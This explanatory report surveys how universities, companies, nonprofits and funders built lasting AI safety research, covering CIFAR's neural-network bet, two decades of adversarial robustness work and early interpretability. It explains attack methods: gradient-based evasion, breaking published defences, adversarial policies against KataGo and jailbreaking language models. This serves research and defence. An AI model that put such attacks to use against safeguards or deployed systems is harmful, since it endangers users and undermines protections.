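# Which institutions have produced lasting AI safety research

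## What is a research bet, and how can one tell that it lasted?

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems fail, how people might misuse them, and what would make either less likely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists the field's open problems, drawing on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It limits technical safety research to work "focused on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", which excludes policy research. It divides this work into four areas. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm would be. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it and checking the result against the specification. Control means monitoring a system once it runs and intervening when it misbehaves. Societal resilience, which became a separate area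 only in the 2026 edition, prepares society for the failures and misuse that still occur.

AI safety research includes several kinds of work. Researchers who study adversarial robustness alter an image by amounts too small for a person to notice, until a model misreads it, and then try to build models that are not fooled by such changes. Interpretability researchers look inside a trained model to try to work out why it produces its outputs. Others run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. Much of this work now concerns frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, which only a few companies train.

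Parts of the field had a poor reputation for a long time. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article on how safety researchers organise themselves, traces modern work on alignment (making AI act in accordance with human values) to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded about 25 years ago. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Attitudes have since improved, and applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

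### Four settings

Safety researchers draw their salaries from four kinds of institution, and the contributors to the Singapore document come from all of them.

| Setting | Examples among the contributors' employers | Who usually pays | Who usually sets the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | UC Berkeley, Tsinghua University | Public research councils, foundations, donors | Individual professors, within what funders will support |
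| Company | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Investors and customers | Company leadership, with varying freedom for researchers |
| Nonprofit | FAR.AI, Center for AI Safety | Mostly philanthropic donors | Founders and staff, within their donors' interests |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute, Korea AI Safety Institute | Taxpayers | Ministers and officials |

In this report, a researcher's setting means only their employer, because the money and the agenda often come from elsewhere. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with transformative AI, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The recipients include universities, nonprofits and individual researchers. Governments also fund work across institutions. According to IISD's *Expert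 Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the UK government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science, and housed its secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a professor in Montreal.

Research settings also change quickly. Jacob Hilton, who studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial concerns there, but that this would probably be different now. University researchers still choose their own questions more freely than most, but the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

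### Bets, and four tests of whether they lasted

A research bet is a line of research that someone makes sacrifices to pursue before most of the field thinks it worthwhile. An odd idea that takes only an afternoon to try is not a bet, and neither is an expensive project that everyone already admires. The sacrifice can be money, but for young researchers it is more often career prospects, because reviewers reject their papers and jobs go to people with more respectable topics. A computer science student who took up alignment in 2010 was making a bet, while one who does so now, when Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic", is mostly following demand.

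Four tests help to decide whether a bet lasted:

- Continuity: about ten years after the first work, people are still actively pursuing it. A new name does not matter. An occasional polite citation is not enough.
- Spread: researchers in another setting have taken it up with their own staff and for their own reasons.
- Use: people outside the research community have come to depend on it, for instance by building it into the release of a model, a technical standard or a law.
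- Standing: its main claims have survived scrutiny, preferably from people who would have enjoyed overturning them.

A line of work is durable if, about ten years on, people still pursue it, others outside the founding group use it, and nobody has refuted it. The ten-year threshold is a convention, but a sensible one, because ten years is longer than a typical first grant or the time the first doctoral students take to finish, so somebody must have decided at least once to continue the work. Several important lines of safety research are less than ten years old, so any verdict on them is provisional.

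An assessment must also specify whether the question, the method or the organisation is supposed to have lasted. A question is something researchers want to know, a method is a procedure for finding something out or building something, and an organisation houses or funds the researchers. The three can have very different lifespans. An organisation may survive by changing what it studies, a question may outlast several organisations that worked on it, and a method may fall out of use because it led to a better one. Anyone who scores all three together will credit an organisation with the survival of an idea it dropped, or count an idea as a failure because an organisation closed.

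### Neural networks when they were unpopular

The history of artificial neural networks, the technology behind every current frontier model, is a settled case that shows how the tests work. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes a number on to the next layer. Training means finding good weights. One way is to change a single weight slightly, keep the change if the network's answers improve, and repeat this for every weight, but that is extremely slow. Backpropagation is much faster. It compares the network's output with the correct answer and carries the error backwards through the layers to work out how changing each weight would affect the output, without testing the weights one by one.

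Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto worked on neural networks through most of the years when they were out of favour. In his slide presentation *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, he describes them as having been "wiped out" twice. In the 1960s, networks with a single layer of features lost to symbolic AI, which programmed computers with explicit rules. Backpropagation revived them in the 1980s, with "lots of hype plus a few real applications". Then in the 1990s other machine learning methods worked better on the modest datasets of the time, so the sceptics of that decade were reading the available evidence correctly.

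The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a nonprofit that brings scientists together across disciplines, backed Hinton twice. Its first programme, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society, began in 1983 and ran for about a decade, according to the timeline in CIFAR's *40 years*. Hinton joined in 1987, when he moved to Canada, and the support lapsed in the mid-1990s. In 2004, Hinton proposed a second programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, with Bengio, David Fleet and others, and led it for ten years (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*).

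About 15 people, including computer scientists, biologists and engineers, met in a Vancouver hotel to make their case to Mel Silverman, a physician by training who advised CIFAR on which programmes to back. Silverman persuaded the institute to commit about $10 million over ten years. For a group of that size, this is less than $70,000 per person per year, too little to run a laboratory.

ISED (2022), the Canadian government department that provides part of CIFAR's budget, evaluated the institute's work from 2016 to 2021. It reported that CIFAR mainly pays for researchers to meet, while the federal research councils pay for salaries and equipment. Members stay at their home universities. If the arrangement was similar in 2004, the programme sustained a community whose members had colleagues who took the subject seriously and a way to recruit. The first summer school, a week in Toronto in 2005,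 had 28 competitively selected participants. Sandusky puts the school's alumni at more than 2,700 two decades later.

The bet does well on continuity. CIFAR's page for the programme, now called *Learning in Machines & Brains*, lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025. But CIFAR renews most of its programmes at least once, as Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* points out, and has kept one on gravity going since 1986. The amount of neural network research that continues without CIFAR's help is better evidence that the bet lasted.

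The work spread quickly once it produced results. In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a year-old company that Hinton had founded with two graduate students. The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy* describes the subsequent exodus of professors and students to American companies. The Logic's *Canada helped lay the foundations for today’s AI boom* reports that members of the early Canadian group later did basic work at Apple, Google and OpenAI. CIFAR now lists a Google DeepMind researcher as co-director of the programme and an Anthropic researcher among its fellows.

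Hinton dates three practical breakthroughs: speech recognition in 2009 and image classification in 2012, both at Toronto, and machine translation in 2014 at Montreal. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple then "all bet the farm". CIFAR first renewed the programme in 2008, a year before the earliest breakthrough, when a reviewer who insisted on practical use would have had good grounds to stop it.

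Standing is harder to judge, because the programme had two aims. Its members wanted to work out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to use those insights to build machines that learn in similar ways. Researchers now widely accept that networks with many layers can learn useful features from data. The use of such networks is called deep learning, and Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for developing it. Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. There is much less agreement about the brain. In 1992 Hinton predicted that work on artificial networks would converge on the methods that evolution had found, and that a great deal of data about the brain would then suddenly make sense. CIFAR's programme is still trying to work out how the brain learns.

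Scoring the question, method and organisation separately shows that one method in this successful bet did not last. The question of how a many-layered network could learn lasted beyond the end of the 1983 programme, and so did backpropagation. But the method that made the group's name in 2006 was used only briefly. Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh, and then Bengio and colleagues, trained deep networks one layer at a time on unlabelled data before adjusting the whole network. With larger labelled datasets and faster processors, researchers found that they could usually skip this step, and most of them did. (The "pre-training" of today's language models is a different procedure.) The organisation still exists, under a new name and new directors.

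### Where the tests can mislead

Most of this story comes from the winners. CIFAR tells it in its own publications, and Hinton told it in slides that also explained the plans and funding of a new institute for the same technology. Nobody has the same incentive to record an unfashionable proposal from 2004 that produced nothing. This survivorship bias limits what any success story can teach about research settings. Backing one winner looks much more impressive if a nonprofit backed two long shots than if it backed two hundred. ISED counted 18 CIFAR research programmes between 2016 and 2021, and few people outside their fields could name a second one. Early safety research that faded offers a partial check, but failed projects that left a website are easier to find than those that were never published.

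Deciding who deserves credit is even harder. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton credited a group that CIFAR had brought together with reviving interest in deep networks around 2006. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, calls this misleading in his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. He objects that the three refer only to their own laboratories, that many researchers had been using an older type of deep network for decades, and that closely related work from 2003 had other funders. The C.D. Howe Institute (2025), a Canadian think tank, concedes that "every success has many mothers" and that many people think Schmidhuber has had too little credit. Schmidhuber's objection weakens any claim that CIFAR's group alone kept research on deep networks going, but it does not show that the group would have achieved as much without CIFAR.

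That is a counterfactual, and about the only way to assess it is to ask people, as ISED did in its survey of CIFAR's researchers. Of the 160 who answered, 38 said that their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. Of the 163 who answered a companion question, 100 said that it might have happened anyway, but with some loss of scope, quality or timing. The respondents had benefited from the funding, the survey as a whole had a response rate of 30%, and it covers all of CIFAR's programmes long after 2004. Still, the pattern is plausible, because this kind of funding more often improves or speeds up research than makes it possible. Some of what decided the outcome was also beyond the control of any funder of basic research. Hinton himself says that deep networks work "amazingly well" when they have a lot of data and computing power, and CIFAR's $10 million bought little of either.

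Researchers also move between institutions, so a career can't always be credited to a single setting. The title slide of Hinton's presentation lists Google's research team in Toronto and the nonprofit Vector Institute, and Hinton was also a University of Toronto professor. In safety research, Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, where the evaluation group METR began, and then became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The least bad rule is to credit the setting that employed people when they did the work, and to list who paid for it separately. By that rule, neural networks in 2004 were a university bet. Taxpayers and private donors funded it, a nonprofit picked the people who would meet, and companies received much of the return.

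A line of work can also last because it is fashionable or because a wealthy funder likes it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has made this complaint about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations. According to Transformer, he called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe made a gentler version of the point in 2024, noting that students need advisors and funders need people to fund. Whether or not they are right, money and fashion affect both continuity and spread. Even use can mislead, since a legislature can require a test that does not measure what it is supposed to. Only standing bears directly on whether a bet was correct, and it is usually the slowest to settle. In the late 1990s, more than ten years after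 backpropagation had revived them, neural networks would have earned a mediocre score because they had only a few real applications and rival methods did better on the datasets of the day.

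## How did research on adversarial robustness last for two decades?

People who filtered email worried about adversarial robustness early on. A filter trained on last year's spam works until spammers find out which words it looks for. In the early 2000s, spammers split suspicious words with punctuation and padded their messages with innocent ones. Machine learning had no ready solution, because its standard methods assume that new data will resemble the training data, and spammers have a strong incentive to make their messages different.

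### Spam and malware, 2004 to 2013

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and three colleagues at the University of Washington (2004) treated the contest between spammer and filter as a game. The filter adds up the evidence from the words in an email and blocks the email if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer takes a penalty for every change and earns a reward for every message that gets through. The spammer's best plan is to find the changes that bring the total under the threshold with the smallest penalty, and to leave the message alone if that penalty exceeds the reward. The researchers then built a second filter that predicts and allows for this strategy. They tested both filters on a collection that included 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of them when nobody was attacking it, and all 481 when a simulated spammer could add words. Under the same attack,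 the second filter missed 93.

That result depends on each side knowing the other's costs and methods, but real spammers and filter designers don't have that information. The word-adding game never settled down when the team ran it for many rounds. Words that helped the spammer in one round stopped helping in the next and helped again in the one after.

Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge a year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, and showed how an attacker could learn enough about a simple filter to get past it. At Berkeley, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues asked the general question in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). They classified attacks by whether the attacker corrupts the training data or only probes the finished system, whether the target is one particular input or any input that works, and whether the aim is to slip something through or to cause so many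 errors that the owner switches the system off. The group had few answers and described its section on defences as speculative.

Ordinary academic funding supported this work. A Sloan Fellowship supported the Washington paper, while the US National Science Foundation and the research agency of the Department of Homeland Security supported the Berkeley one. The community stayed small. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper by Huang, Joseph and colleagues that grew out of a 2010 talk, still called the subject "an emerging field", though its five authors already worked at Berkeley, Intel, Microsoft and the University of Tübingen. One of them, Blaine Nelson, had worked on the 2006 paper at Berkeley and had moved to Potsdam by 2013. A handful of people like Nelson and a yearly workshop called AISec kept the field going for most of its first decade.

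Many in the field believed at the time that complicated classifiers were safer than simple ones. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it as hard as they could, but only 0.025% of the malicious files got past the nonlinear version. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) recall that this result led their group at the University of Cagliari to ask what would happen if someone designed the attack for that kind of classifier. The gradient of the classifier's score shows which changes to a file would lower the score fastest, so an attacker can make those changes in small steps.

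In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) set a maximum distance between the altered file and the original, then searched within it for the version the classifier rated most likely to be harmless. They easily evaded both neural networks and the other main type of classifier then in use. The attack often worked even when they developed it on a substitute classifier trained on their own data. Šrndić and Laskov were co-authors, so they helped to overturn their own earlier conclusion.

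### Google and the invisible ostrich

A few months later, a group led from Google found the same weakness while trying to understand what deep networks had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, the group searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network classify the image as a different object. The researchers expected the background or the object's shape to change, but the changes were almost invisible.

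Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) called the altered images "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Three of the seven authors worked at Google, and the others at New York University, the University of Montreal and Facebook. They found such examples for every network and every image they tried. In their best-known illustration, a network recognised a series of pictures correctly, then classified them all as ostriches after changes that a person could hardly see. Random noise caused far fewer errors. When noise made handwritten digits barely readable to people, a network still classified about half of them correctly, but it got every digit wrong after a deliberate change around one-sixteenth as large. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different pictures, so the problem was not specific to one model.

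The Google paper made the problem famous, and its readers tended to assume that the problem was new. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject in two years and complained that many of them dated the field to 2014. As members of the Cagliari group, they had a stake in who got credit, but the dates support them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits Szegedy's group with first observing the phenomenon. The Google group did add a much more important target. In 2013 deep networks had just begun to beat other methods at image and speech recognition, and a flaw in them mattered to far more people than a flaw in a PDF scanner.

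### Why tiny changes add up

The attack is a short piece of mathematics. Write an image as a list of numbers x between 0 and 1, with correct label y, and call the model's weights θ. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training changes θ to make the loss small. An attacker leaves θ alone and changes the image instead, looking for a list of small alterations δ that solves this problem:

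maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with no entry of δ larger than ε in either direction

The limit ε stands in for "too small to notice".

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), all at Google, explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why changing each input by a tiny ε is enough to change a model's output. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker moves every input up or down by ε, according to the sign of its weight, so that all the changes push the score the same way. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the score shifts by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs even though each input still changes by only ε.

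An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, gives a model 150,528 inputs. Suppose the average absolute weight is 0.01 and the attacker moves every input by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The score then shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the image shows a panda, this is enough to turn 95% confidence into about 5%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically shift the score by only about 0.015 if all the weights were equally large.

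Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. The attacker uses backpropagation to calculate how changing each input would affect the loss, then moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This single step made one network misread 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits. Goodfellow's group then trained a network on both clean and altered digits, an approach called adversarial training, and its error rate under the same attack fell to 17.9%. The network was still 81% confident on average when it was wrong.

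Linearity explains much of the weakness, but it may not explain all of it. More than ten years later, four researchers who had spent much of their careers on the problem still wrote that the field had struggled to fully understand why the weakness exists.

### The paper that Euro S&P turned down

By 2016 researchers had invented many attacks, most of them built from clever rules of thumb. Nicholas Carlini, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his supervisor David Wagner thought this was the wrong direction. An elaborate attack may fool an undefended network, but it is hard to adapt to the defended networks that need testing. They proposed using gradient descent, the well-studied procedure that trains networks, and measuring every attack against common definitions of a small change. Their own attack searched for the smallest change that would fool the network, running up to 10,000 steps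 at a time.

Carlini later described submitting the paper in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (Carlini, 2022). The attack was so simple that the pair thought little of the paper and planned to send it to the AISec workshop. When the workshop moved its deadline, they submitted it to Euro S&P, a more respected European security conference. One early reviewer wrote a single sentence, telling them to take the work to a machine learning conference. In the final reviews, reviewers found "no real insights", limited novelty and no clear motivation for studying the security of machine learning at all.

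The paper appeared in 2017 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the leading computer security conferences. By August 2022 it was the sixth most cited paper ever published at a security conference. Carlini, who gives the only account of the rejection, attributes most of the paper's success to luck in choosing the topic at the right moment. He believes someone else would have done the work just as well, and he calls citations "a terrible metric of impact". He also admits that he had read none of the research from before 2014.

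If Carlini is right that someone else would have done the work, then the idea did not depend on Berkeley. But Berkeley gave a student the freedom to work on a problem that security reviewers thought belonged to machine learning. Two people could do the project with public datasets, and the only setbacks were a rejection and a short delay.

### Training against the worst case

In 2017 five researchers at MIT combined attack and defence in one formula. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out to find the weights that solve

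minimise over θ the average of [ maximise over δ the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where the average covers the training examples and δ stays within the agreed limit. The inner problem belongs to the attacker, who wants the most damaging change to each image. The outer problem belongs to the defender, who wants weights that keep even that damage small. In practice the computer alternates between the two. It takes a batch of images, attacks each one in several small steps, pulls any change that exceeds the limit back inside it, and then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked images correctly.

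A low value of the formula would guarantee safety against every permitted change, but only if the computer finds the worst one, and nobody can be sure of that for a deep network. The MIT group therefore attacked the same images from as many as 100,000 random starting points. The attacks ended in different places with very similar losses. This was good evidence, though not proof, that a much worse change would be hard to find.

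The defence partly worked. Against the strongest attacks the group tried, its network for handwritten digits classified more than 89% of images correctly, and its network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, classified 46% correctly. The group also found that robust networks have to be considerably larger than ordinary ones. It published its code and invited everyone to try to break the models.

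### Breaking the defences

Other defences were appearing faster than anyone could check them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker who knew everything about the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that seven of them relied on accidentally hiding the gradient. This made the usual attacks fail, although the adversarial examples still existed.

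A defence that cleans up an image before classifying it shows how this happens. If the cleaning step's output changes in jumps, a tiny change to the image has either no effect or a sudden one, so the gradient is useless. But the cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, so an attacker can calculate the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong at every step, but it is accurate enough for the attack to work over many steps. With this and two related techniques, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Accuracy fell to zero for several defences that were supposed to keep it high.

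Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not hide the gradient. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the new attacks, close to what the MIT group had claimed. The other, a variation on adversarial training, kept 15%. The test left out two defences with mathematical proofs, so its results don't cover that approach.

Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen newer defences from the three main machine learning conferences and circumvented all thirteen. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* notes that more researchers were testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. The share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, but the tests were too weak. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defences by applying existing techniques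 more carefully. Twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one did not reply.

The group picked papers that illustrated different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen defences does not show how often defences fail in general. But the group published every result from its initial selection, and all thirteen defences had passed expert review.

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) offered some reasons why flawed defences kept being published. Each big conference was receiving between fifty and a hundred defences, far more than the few qualified reviewers could examine. Researchers who had spent six months on a defence also gained nothing by breaking it, since conferences rarely accept negative results. Such failures are unlikely to be corrected unless someone is willing to spend months on other people's mistakes. In both re-evaluations,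 a small group from a few universities and Google did this work. Mądry, whose own defence had survived the first re-evaluation, helped to run the second.

### Other sponsors

The US military began funding robustness research on a larger scale in 2019, when its research agency DARPA announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams under a four-year agreement. Other participants, including IBM and MITRE, released a shared testbed and a toolbox of attacks and defences. The re-evaluations had shown that defences could pass by facing only weak attacks, and a common set of tests makes this harder. DARPA programmes are set up with an end date, so it makes sense for them to fund tools that others can keep using.

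Philanthropists began funding this research at about the same time, because they were worried about advanced AI rather than spam or military systems. Around 2021, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made grants for adversarial robustness to university groups, including Wagner's at Berkeley and Mądry's at MIT. Both groups were already well known, so the grants extended work that other funders had started.

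In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tried adversarial training on language. They trained a classifier to block any continuation of a story in which somebody gets hurt, paid contractors to find passages that slipped through, and retrained it on those passages. This doubled the time a contractor using a search tool needed to find a failure, from 13 minutes to 26. The improvement was real, but the result was still poor because the project aimed to make failures extremely rare.

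FAR.AI, another nonprofit, helped show that the problem persists even in systems that are very good at their task. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to play against KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat it. It had learned to steer KataGo into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged, and human players could learn to do the same. In a follow-up the next year, FAR.AI researchers tested three defences, and newly trained attack programs defeated all three.

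There is also now a market for this work. Gray Swan, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, tests the security of AI systems and runs a public arena where people compete to break them.

### Is any of it working?

Researchers have worked on adversarial robustness continuously since 2004, in all kinds of institution and for many different reasons, and the work never depended on one employer or funder. The basic attack has also lasted. MIT's 2017 version is recognisably Cagliari's method of following the gradient within a fixed limit. Adversarial training has outlasted most rival defences, although its results are modest.

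Since then the field has turned to large language models, where an attacker tries to get a model to produce something harmful or to misuse the tools it controls. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this shift has made matters worse because the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. The four researchers, based at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, include Tramèr and Carlini, who both did much to establish the field's standards. Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025.

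An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image produces a wrong label, so anyone can count the successes. An attack on a language model succeeds if the model gives a "harmful" answer, but harm has no formal definition. Language models also have no natural counterpart to ε, the limit on the size of the change, because developers want a model to refuse certain requests however they are worded. An attacker who has a copy of the model can even retrain it.

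Mathematics also helps less with text than with images. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but text is made of separate units that can't be changed gradually. Automated searches for attacks therefore work poorly, and human experts still find the strongest ones. A defender who can't compute the strongest attack can only train against attacks that people have already found.

Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer was harmful. The judge makes mistakes, an attacker can fool it, and a defence that resembles the judge will get a better score than it deserves. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a result from spring may be impossible to reproduce in autumn.

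The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may well be harder to attack on average, but warn that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress". Their main objection is that, in the worst case, a determined attacker can still break most models. They also present several opposing views, including that the field only looks stuck because it has moved from toy problems to real ones.

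Optimists can reasonably point to progress in how the field evaluates defences. In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini complained that researchers kept publishing defences that undergraduates could break, and compared this unfavourably with cryptography, where about six years of work had produced a cipher that was "basically perfect". But he also said that the field had become very good at evaluating defences, at least when people made the effort. Much of this progress consists of knowing how to use gradients properly, which is less useful when the input is text.

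Certified defences are a second area, and Carlini was most surprised by how well they had come to work on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard method in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote among the model's answers. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no small change to the original image can alter the outcome. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the winning answer gets at least 99% of the votes, the guarantee covers every change with a length of up to about 1.16, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moving all 150,528 numbers in the earlier example by 1/255 gives a length of about 1.52, so the guarantee would not cover that change. No future attack can break the guarantee, but it covers only small changes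 and requires a meaningful measure of distance, which language models lack.

The third area is practical protection. Developers now surround their models with filters and train them against known attacks, and Rando and colleagues agree that these layers have clearly helped to protect users from harmful content. This is also the best evidence that people outside the research community use this work. But the layers are complicated and companies keep many of the details secret, so outsiders can't easily examine a commercial chatbot's whole system of defences and test whether it works, as Athalye and Tramèr did with published defences.

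## How did interpretability grow across companies, universities and nonprofits?

In 2009, three years before a deep network first won the main image recognition contest, Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues at the University of Montreal described a method that can help researchers see what a network has learned. It uses the network's gradient, which attackers also use to find pixel changes that produce a wrong answer. Researchers start with random noise, choose one neuron (one of the network's units), and keep changing the pixels in whatever direction makes the neuron respond more strongly. The noise gradually turns into a picture of something the neuron detects, such as stripes or a dog's ear.

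Universities produced several of interpretability's basic tools, often years before the field became closely associated with a few companies, above all Anthropic. One of the simplest of these tools has held up better than the method that made the companies' work famous.

### Early university work

In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University traced a neuron's response back through the layers to the pixels that caused it. They also slid a grey square across photographs to see which parts, when hidden, lowered the probability the network gave to the right answer. Their pictures showed that the early layers of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest were missing a lot of detail. When Zeiler and Fergus gave it smaller, more closely spaced filters, it made fewer mistakes, and interpretability has rarely led so directly to a better network since.

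At MIT, David Bau, who had returned to university after a career as a software engineer, wanted to measure what neurons detect instead of judging it by eye. For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues collected about 63,000 images with labels for more than 1,000 concepts, including objects, materials and colours. They marked the areas of each image where a neuron responded most strongly and compared them with the labelled areas. A neuron's score for a concept is the overlap between the two areas divided by the total area they cover. If a neuron responds to 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 800, and 300 pixels belong to both, the score is 300 ÷ 1,500, or 0.2. The team used a generous threshold, counting any neuron that scored above 0.04 as a detector. They then replaced the neurons with random mixtures of them that together carried the same information. The mixtures matched far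 fewer concepts, which suggested that individual neurons matched concepts for some reason beyond the information they carried.

In 2022 Kevin Meng, Bau and colleagues tried to find where a language model stores a fact, and to rewrite it. They gave the model a prompt about the Space Needle and scrambled the numbers that represented the name, so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored its internal states one at a time and found that certain states in the middle layers brought the answer back. When the team changed the weights in one such layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also gave matching answers to related questions. A year later, however, Peter Hase and colleagues found that this kind of tracing hardly helped predict which layer was best to edit. Bau now works at Northeastern University and leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, which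 gives researchers remote access to the internals of large open models.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, relied more on probing, which Guillaume Alain and Bengio described in 2016. A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. The researcher leaves the model unchanged, collects the activations h for many sentences, and looks for weights w and a constant b such that

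w · h + b

is positive when a sentence has some property, such as a plural subject, and negative when it doesn't. If such a simple calculation also works on new sentences, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning of Stanford used a related method to recover much of the grammatical structure of sentences from BERT, a Google language model.

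The researchers who used probes also quickly found weaknesses in them. A probe may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Percy Liang checked for this by giving each word an arbitrary label, and some probes learned those labels too. Even a good probe shows only that the model contains the information, which the model may never use. Yanai Elazar and colleagues at Bar-Ilan University therefore removed a property from the activations and checked whether the model's predictions changed.

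### Chris Olah's three employers

Chris Olah had no university degree when he joined Google Brain, a deep learning research group, and was best known for blog posts that explained neural networks with unusually good diagrams. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert improved the Montreal method so that its pictures no longer filled with meaningless fine patterns. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) combined these pictures with estimates of how much each part of the network contributed to an answer. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, a reader could see where the network had detected floppy ears and how much this raised the score for "Labrador retriever". Google supplied salaries, computing power, skilled collaborators and InceptionV1, the image network the researchers studied.

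Both articles appeared in Distill, an online journal that Olah and Shan Carter started with several others in 2017. Unlike most journals, Distill published interactive web pages and gave researchers credit for explaining something well, with reviewers assessing clarity as well as correctness. Researchers could list its articles on a CV as journal publications. In July 2021 its volunteer editors, who were burning out, announced a hiatus, and the journal has not resumed publishing. They also doubted that such articles needed a journal, since authors could publish them on their own websites. Olah's team at Anthropic now does this with its Transformer Circuits Thread, which looks much like Distill but does not have a journal's independent reviewers.

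Olah moved to OpenAI in 2018. The company's interest in safety most likely attracted him, since he had already written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Dario Amodei and others, and Amodei was by then a research leader there. OpenAI let Olah build a team that could spend about two years examining one network in detail. The network was still Google's InceptionV1, which anyone could download, so OpenAI mainly provided time and staff.

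The team set out its programme in *Zoom In* (2020). A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a car window. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars. It has positive weights for windows in the upper part of the area it covers and wheels in the lower part, and negative weights for windows at the bottom and wheels at the top. These weights show how the network assembles a car from its parts. The team also suggested that different networks learn similar features and circuits. If so, work on one network would help researchers understand others.

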